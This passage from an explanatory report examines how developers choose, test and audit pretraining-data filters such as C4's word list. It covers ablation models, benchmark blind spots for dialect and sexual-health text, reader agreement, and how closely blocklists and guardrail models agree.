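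Developers of open corpora can avoid some of the damage by labelling pages instead of deleting them, so that each team using the corpus decides what to remove. According to Penedo and colleagues, the address filter in the 2022 version of OSCAR is optional, so a team building a chatbot for schools can leave out sexual-health pages that another team wants to keep.

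## How do developers choose filters and check what they remove?

Developers usually choose filters by training small models on differently filtered text and comparing the models' scores on standard tests. These tests contain hardly any dialect, writing about sexual minorities or questions on sexual health, so a filter can delete much of that text without lowering the scores. Someone has to examine the deleted text to find out what a filter has removed.

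### Testing filters on small models

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the usual method, which the team used to build FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. To judge a filter, they trained ablation models, small models used only to compare data choices, on the same text with and without the filter applied. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on about 28 billion tokens drawn at random from one version of the text. The team trained two models per version, with different samples and initial weights, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. If a filter raised the average without removing too much text, they kept it and tested the next filter on top of it.

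Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, turned this method into a competition. Entrants filter text from a common pool of 240 trillion tokens and train models with a fixed recipe, at sizes from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The organisers score the models on 53 tasks. Because some tasks are easier to guess than others, they convert each accuracy *a* to

(*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

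where *g* is the accuracy of random guessing. An accuracy of 40 percent on questions with four choices becomes 0.15 / 0.75, or 20 percent.

The best filter from DataComp-LM's organisers was a simple classifier trained to recognise text that resembles answers to instructions and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain words. They kept the top 10 percent of documents because this gave better scores than keeping 15 or 20 percent. The result was DCLM-Baseline, one of the corpora in which Deas and colleagues found the least African American English.

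The method assumes that large models would rank the filters in the same order as small ones. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DataDecide* with 25 versions of pretraining text and models of 14 sizes, up to one billion parameters. For each of the 300 pairs of versions, they checked whether the version that produced the better small model also produced the better one-billion-parameter model. With small models of 150 million parameters, it did in about 80 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

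The mistakes are probably most common when two versions of the text are nearly equal, as they may be when only one filter differs. Chance also affects the scores. When Magnusson and colleagues retrained their largest models with different random seeds, the standard deviation on a single benchmark was up to 2 points for some versions.

Developers act on differences between filters that are small compared with the noise in a single benchmark score. Penedo and colleagues tested 16 filters of their own, and the average scores ranged only from 42.0 to 42.9 percent. If every benchmark score had a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors were independent, the difference between two averages over eight benchmarks and two models would have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The real noise was probably smaller, because the team chose benchmarks with stable scores. They also confirmed the main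 steps with longer training runs. Even so, tests like these can't reliably rank filters whose effects are small.

### Has C4's word list been through this test?

Penedo and colleagues examined C4's filtering rules because models trained on C4 still beat their own models on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the likely continuation of a passage. They applied the rules to text from April 2019, the month C4's text came from.

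| Rule from C4 | Tokens removed | Effect on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only lines that end in punctuation | about 30% | Largest gain from a single rule |
| Limits on word length | 4.3% | Small gain |
| No curly brackets | 2.8% | Small gain |
| No "lorem ipsum", Javascript or policy notices | under 0.5% each | Not tested separately |
| All of these except the punctuation rule | about 7% | Larger gain than from the punctuation rule alone |

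The rules they report testing don't include the word list, although they mention it elsewhere in the paper when describing C4. They don't explain the omission, but it is unlikely to be an oversight, because one of them, Colin Raffel, was the first author of the paper that introduced C4.

With all the tested rules applied, the FineWeb model matched C4's score on HellaSwag. This suggests that the word list wasn't the reason for C4's good score. But the evidence is weak, because the two corpora also differed in how their text was extracted and deduplicated, and FineWeb's text had already been filtered using a list of adult web addresses.

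The team rejected the punctuation rule because it deleted too much text, even though the rule had a benefit. The same objection applies to C4's word list, which deletes 21 percent of tokens. A developer who followed this reasoning would want evidence of a large benefit before using the list.

Nobody seems to have published evidence of how the blocklist alone affects a model's general knowledge. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained with and without the list, but they measured toxicity rather than general knowledge. Li and colleagues found that C4 scored lowest of four corpora, but those corpora differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one filter. Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 versions of training text, including C4, but not C4 without the blocklist.

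Developers often adopt several filters together, so they may never test a filter for harmful text separately. FineWeb's developers took their list of blocked web addresses from the RefinedWeb corpus and tested it only in combination with a language detector and a set of quality rules. Li and colleagues also adopted RefinedWeb's rules, after finding that RefinedWeb scored best of the four corpora they compared.

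### Losses that don't affect the scores

Even a careful test of the word list could miss most of the damage described in earlier sections. One reason is that every ablation model trains on the same number of tokens. A filter can delete a fifth of the corpus without reducing the amount of text these models train on, as long as enough remains. The loss matters only later, when a developer needs all the available text to train a large model.

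The choice of benchmarks matters more. The eight benchmarks FineWeb's developers used cover common sense, everyday physics, social situations, and school and academic subjects. None of them tests whether a model understands African American English or can write about a same-sex marriage.

Human sexuality is one of MMLU's 57 subjects. If a filter lowered accuracy on that subject by 10 points and changed nothing else, the average over MMLU's subjects would fall by less than 0.2 points. The average of eight benchmarks including MMLU would fall by about 0.02 points, which is far too little to detect.

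The criteria for choosing benchmarks can make it harder to detect what a filter has removed. FineWeb's developers wanted tests on which a small model beats random guessing, which rules out many specialised exams. A developer who keeps only such tests may drop those most likely to reveal a loss of medical text, such as the ones on which Rathi and Radford's models did poorly when trained on ordinary FineWeb.

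FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, shows how far benchmark scores and other measures can diverge. When Penedo and colleagues trained a model on it instead of on FineWeb, accuracy rose from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. They then used the test texts from *Paloma* to measure how well the models predicted different kinds of writing.

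| Text | Perplexity, FineWeb | Perplexity, FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles on biology | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| Wikipedia articles on nutrition | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in White-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

Training on the corpus that scored best on the benchmarks made predictions of tweets much worse, especially tweets in African American English. Perplexity rose 2.3-fold on those tweets and 2.0-fold on tweets in White-aligned English. Much of the rise must come from a general lack of casual writing in the corpus, since perplexity rose on both sets. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also deletes far more than C4's word list does, so these figures don't predict the list's effect. But a developer who looked only at MMLU and ARC would have chosen the corpus that handles dialect worse without knowing it.

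Developers need only a suitable test to measure such a loss. *Deep Ignorance* and Rathi and Radford's study both included questions on the subject being filtered out, because the filtering was meant to make the models fail them, and the failures were easy to see. Developers who filter for other reasons rarely have a motive to test their models on the subjects their filters might be removing.

### What developers disclose

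Outsiders can check a filter only if its developers describe it. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the 55 reports in their survey fall into three rough periods. Reports on early models such as BERT don't discuss harmful training text. After an influential critique of large language models in 2021, several teams developed filters for harmful text and published their methods. More recent reports often follow a standard documentation template, but their descriptions are very general.

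The survey's latest reports date from 2024, so it doesn't cover what developers of today's models disclose. Commercial secrecy is one likely reason for the trend. Penedo and colleagues note that companies often treat their data preparation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets".

Open corpora are much better documented. FineWeb's datasheet lists the filters and warns that a significant number of toxic documents remain. The developers also published their code and the ablation models. They examined how the corpus represents different groups and found that "man" appears much more often than "woman" and that words for religions often appear alongside words about online dating.

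But this analysis covers only the text that the filters kept. A count of the remaining pages can't show whether "woman" is rare in a corpus because it was rare on the web or because a filter deleted the pages that contained it. Dodge and colleagues therefore recommend that developers document where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters excluded.

A few projects make the excluded text available. RedPajama-v2 provides unfiltered web text with labels from the filters of C4 and other corpora, so users can see what each filter would have deleted. Li and colleagues released all of their raw text. Others can use these releases to find out whose writing a filter removes, though the releases don't include that analysis.

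The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. For the removal of harmful text, developers fill in a general description of their measures against illegal content. They don't have to report what share of the text a filter deleted or which groups wrote the deleted text. Most pages that contain a word from the Shutterstock list are legal, so a developer could probably complete the template without mentioning such a list.

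### Reading what a filter has flagged

Reading the text is the most direct way to check whether a filter was right, but people can read only a tiny sample. If 11 of 50 randomly chosen documents are harmless, another random sample of 50 might contain 8 or 15.

A 95 percent confidence interval shows how much this matters. If *p* is the share found in a random sample of *n* documents, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

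[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* at 1.96. For 11 documents in 50, the apparent result for the deleted "lesbian" pages that Dodge and colleagues read, this gives 24 percent plus or minus 11, or roughly 13 to 35 percent. Larger samples narrow the range:

| Documents read | Harmless | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 13% to 35% |
| 200 | 44 | 17% to 28% |
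| 1,000 | 220 | 20% to 25% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as much reading. The formula also accounts only for sampling error. It assumes every judgement is correct, but readers often disagree about what is harmful.

#### How well readers agree

The two students who read 500 sentences for the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues agreed on whether to keep or remove 85 percent of them. Because both wanted to keep most of the text, they would often have agreed even if their answers had been unrelated.

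Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader chose each answer. The students' kappa was 0.46 and their *p*ₒ was 0.85, so *p*ₑ was about 0.72. Their agreement was slightly less than halfway from chance to perfect.

The share of sentences a team keeps also depends on how it combines the two students' judgments. If both students removed sentences at the same rate, each removed about 83 of the 500, but they agreed on only about 46 of those. The team would then keep 91 percent of the sample if it deleted only the sentences both students rejected, and 76 percent if it deleted every sentence that either student rejected. The audit doesn't report which rule, if any, it used to find that the students would keep 88.5 percent of filter-flagged sentences.

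Training the readers better might not help much. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate the toxicity of text from language models and found a similar level of agreement, 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that can handle more than two raters. In a study by Deas and colleagues, three native speakers of African American English agreed even less about which texts in the dialect were inappropriate.

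The students' reasons partly explain the difficulty. They marked 76 sentences as worth keeping for their practical information, including one about examining the inside of warts, and 54 for their political viewpoint. They also recommended removing an advertisement for webcam sex because it objectifies sex workers, but keeping an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because removing it would make sex workers less visible. Both positions are defensible, but a developer couldn't write one rule that follows both. The students also saw isolated sentences, whereas C4's list deletes whole pages, and a seemingly harmless sentence may come from a harmful page.

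#### Why the choice of sentences matters

The audit's emphasis on sentences where the filters and guardrails disagreed helps find difficult cases, but it distorts the overall share of flagged sentences that readers would keep. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 sentences and guardrails also flag 8,000 of them. If readers would keep 70 percent of those 8,000 and 95 percent of the other 2,000, they would keep 75 percent overall. In a sample with equal numbers of both kinds, they would keep 82.5 percent.

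Weighting each kind of sentence by its share of all flagged text would correct for this. The audit doesn't report such a correction, and Stranisci and colleagues call the reading a first pass. The reading is still useful evidence that people would keep much of what filters delete, but the true share could be well below 88.5 percent.

### How far filters and safety models agree

Reading is slow, so a developer might instead compare a filter with a more sophisticated system. The audit did this for its four filters and three guardrails, again using kappa.

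| Systems compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.60 |
| Shutterstock list and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 |
| Shutterstock list and MD-Judge | 0.50 |
| Llama-Guard and MD-Judge | 0.34 |
| Llama-Guard and Qwen3Guard | 0.30 |
| Shutterstock list and Llama-Guard | 0.25 |

A word list from 2012 agreed with two modern safety models more closely than Meta's Llama-Guard did. The other three filters agreed only weakly with every safety model. The agreement scores may be slightly off, because the counts of flagged and unflagged sentences add up to about 21,600 more than the audit's total for this comparison.

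Llama-Guard and the filters disagree partly because they were designed to detect different things. Llama-Guard uses categories from Meta's usage policy. More than two thirds of its warnings on sentences that had passed every filter concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters was meant to detect. A low kappa therefore doesn't show that either system works badly.

A high kappa between a blocklist and a guardrail model doesn't show that either works well. Guardrails may flag sexual words in much the same way as the Shutterstock list does, and they also flagged text about women and transgender people more often than text about men and cisgender people. A developer who checked the list against Qwen3Guard could therefore take agreement as evidence that the list works when both are making the same mistake.

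How a developer reports agreement between two filters also matters, because the percentage depends on which filter's flags are used as the total. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's study of named people, profanity-check flagged 90 percent of the 459 sentences that Perspective flagged, but Perspective flagged only about 19 percent of the 2,155 sentences that profanity-check flagged. Reporting only the first figure would suggest that the two classifiers are close to interchangeable.

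### How to audit a filter

Developers can audit a filter better if, before running it, they set it to save each page it removes, along with the page's address, the rule it broke and the listed words it contained. For C4, the removed text would take up about 75 gigabytes when compressed, a quarter of the size of the corpus itself. A developer could then find how many pages would return if "sex" came off the list by counting those in which it was the only match.

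Removal rates also need a denominator, the number of pages of each kind that reached the filter. The flag rates in the 2026 audit are hard to interpret because they lack one. Invented figures for two kinds of page show what a useful report might contain:

| | Sexual-health advice | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that reached the filter | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Pages deleted | 14,000 | 60,000 |
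| Removal rate | 70% | 12% |
| Harmless pages in a random sample of 200 deleted | 150 | 60 |
| Estimated harmless pages deleted | 10,500 | 18,000 |

The filter deletes more harmless forum posts than harmless sexual-health pages, but this hardly changes what a model can learn from forums. The harmless sexual-health pages it deletes make up more than half of all sexual-health pages. A report needs to give both removal rates and totals to show both facts.

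The readers should see both kept and deleted pages, unlabelled and in random order, so that the filter's decisions don't influence them. The kept pages show how much unwanted text the filter missed. At least two people should judge each page, and the report should state how closely they agreed and how the team settled disagreements. Stranisci and colleagues recommend consulting members of the affected groups, who may recognise a reclaimed slur or a community's humour where other readers see abuse.

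When developers publish the results, other teams can decide whether the filter suits their purpose. Stranisci and colleagues suggest that every word list should come with figures on how often it flags text about different groups. Hong and colleagues, who audited a filter for images and captions, also want developers to justify what they count as good data and to open their datasets to independent audits.

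#### Testing the trained models

An audit of the removed text can't show whether removing it makes a model worse, so a developer has to train models with and without the filter, at least twice each, and test them on the kinds of text the filter deletes.

Small models may get nearly all the difficult questions wrong, whichever version of the text they are trained on. Magnusson and colleagues found that it can help to measure the probability a model gives to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. On two programming tests that were too hard for their small models, accuracy was almost useless for predicting which text would be better for a larger model. Predictions based on the probabilities were right about 80 percent of the time. Using probabilities didn't help with two mathematics tests, so a developer would need to check that it works for questions on health or dialect.

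Training the models would take little computing time by the standards of the field. *DataComp-LM* estimates that training a model of 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens takes about 240 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Training four models, two for each version of C4, would take 960 hours. Penedo and colleagues used about 80,000 hours for their ablation models.

Developers can also train a model on the deleted text alone. FineWeb's developers did this when a step for removing duplicates gave disappointing results. In one old snapshot, the step had deleted about 90 percent of the text. They removed the duplicates within the deleted text, then trained one model on it and another on the text that was left. The model trained on the deleted text did better. When they looked at the text, they found that the step had kept too many advertisements and keyword lists.

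C4's blocklist deleted about 42 billion tokens, more than enough to train a model in a 28-billion-token test run. Much of the deleted text is pornographic, so the test would be more informative if the developer first set aside the largely sexual documents and trained the model on the rest.
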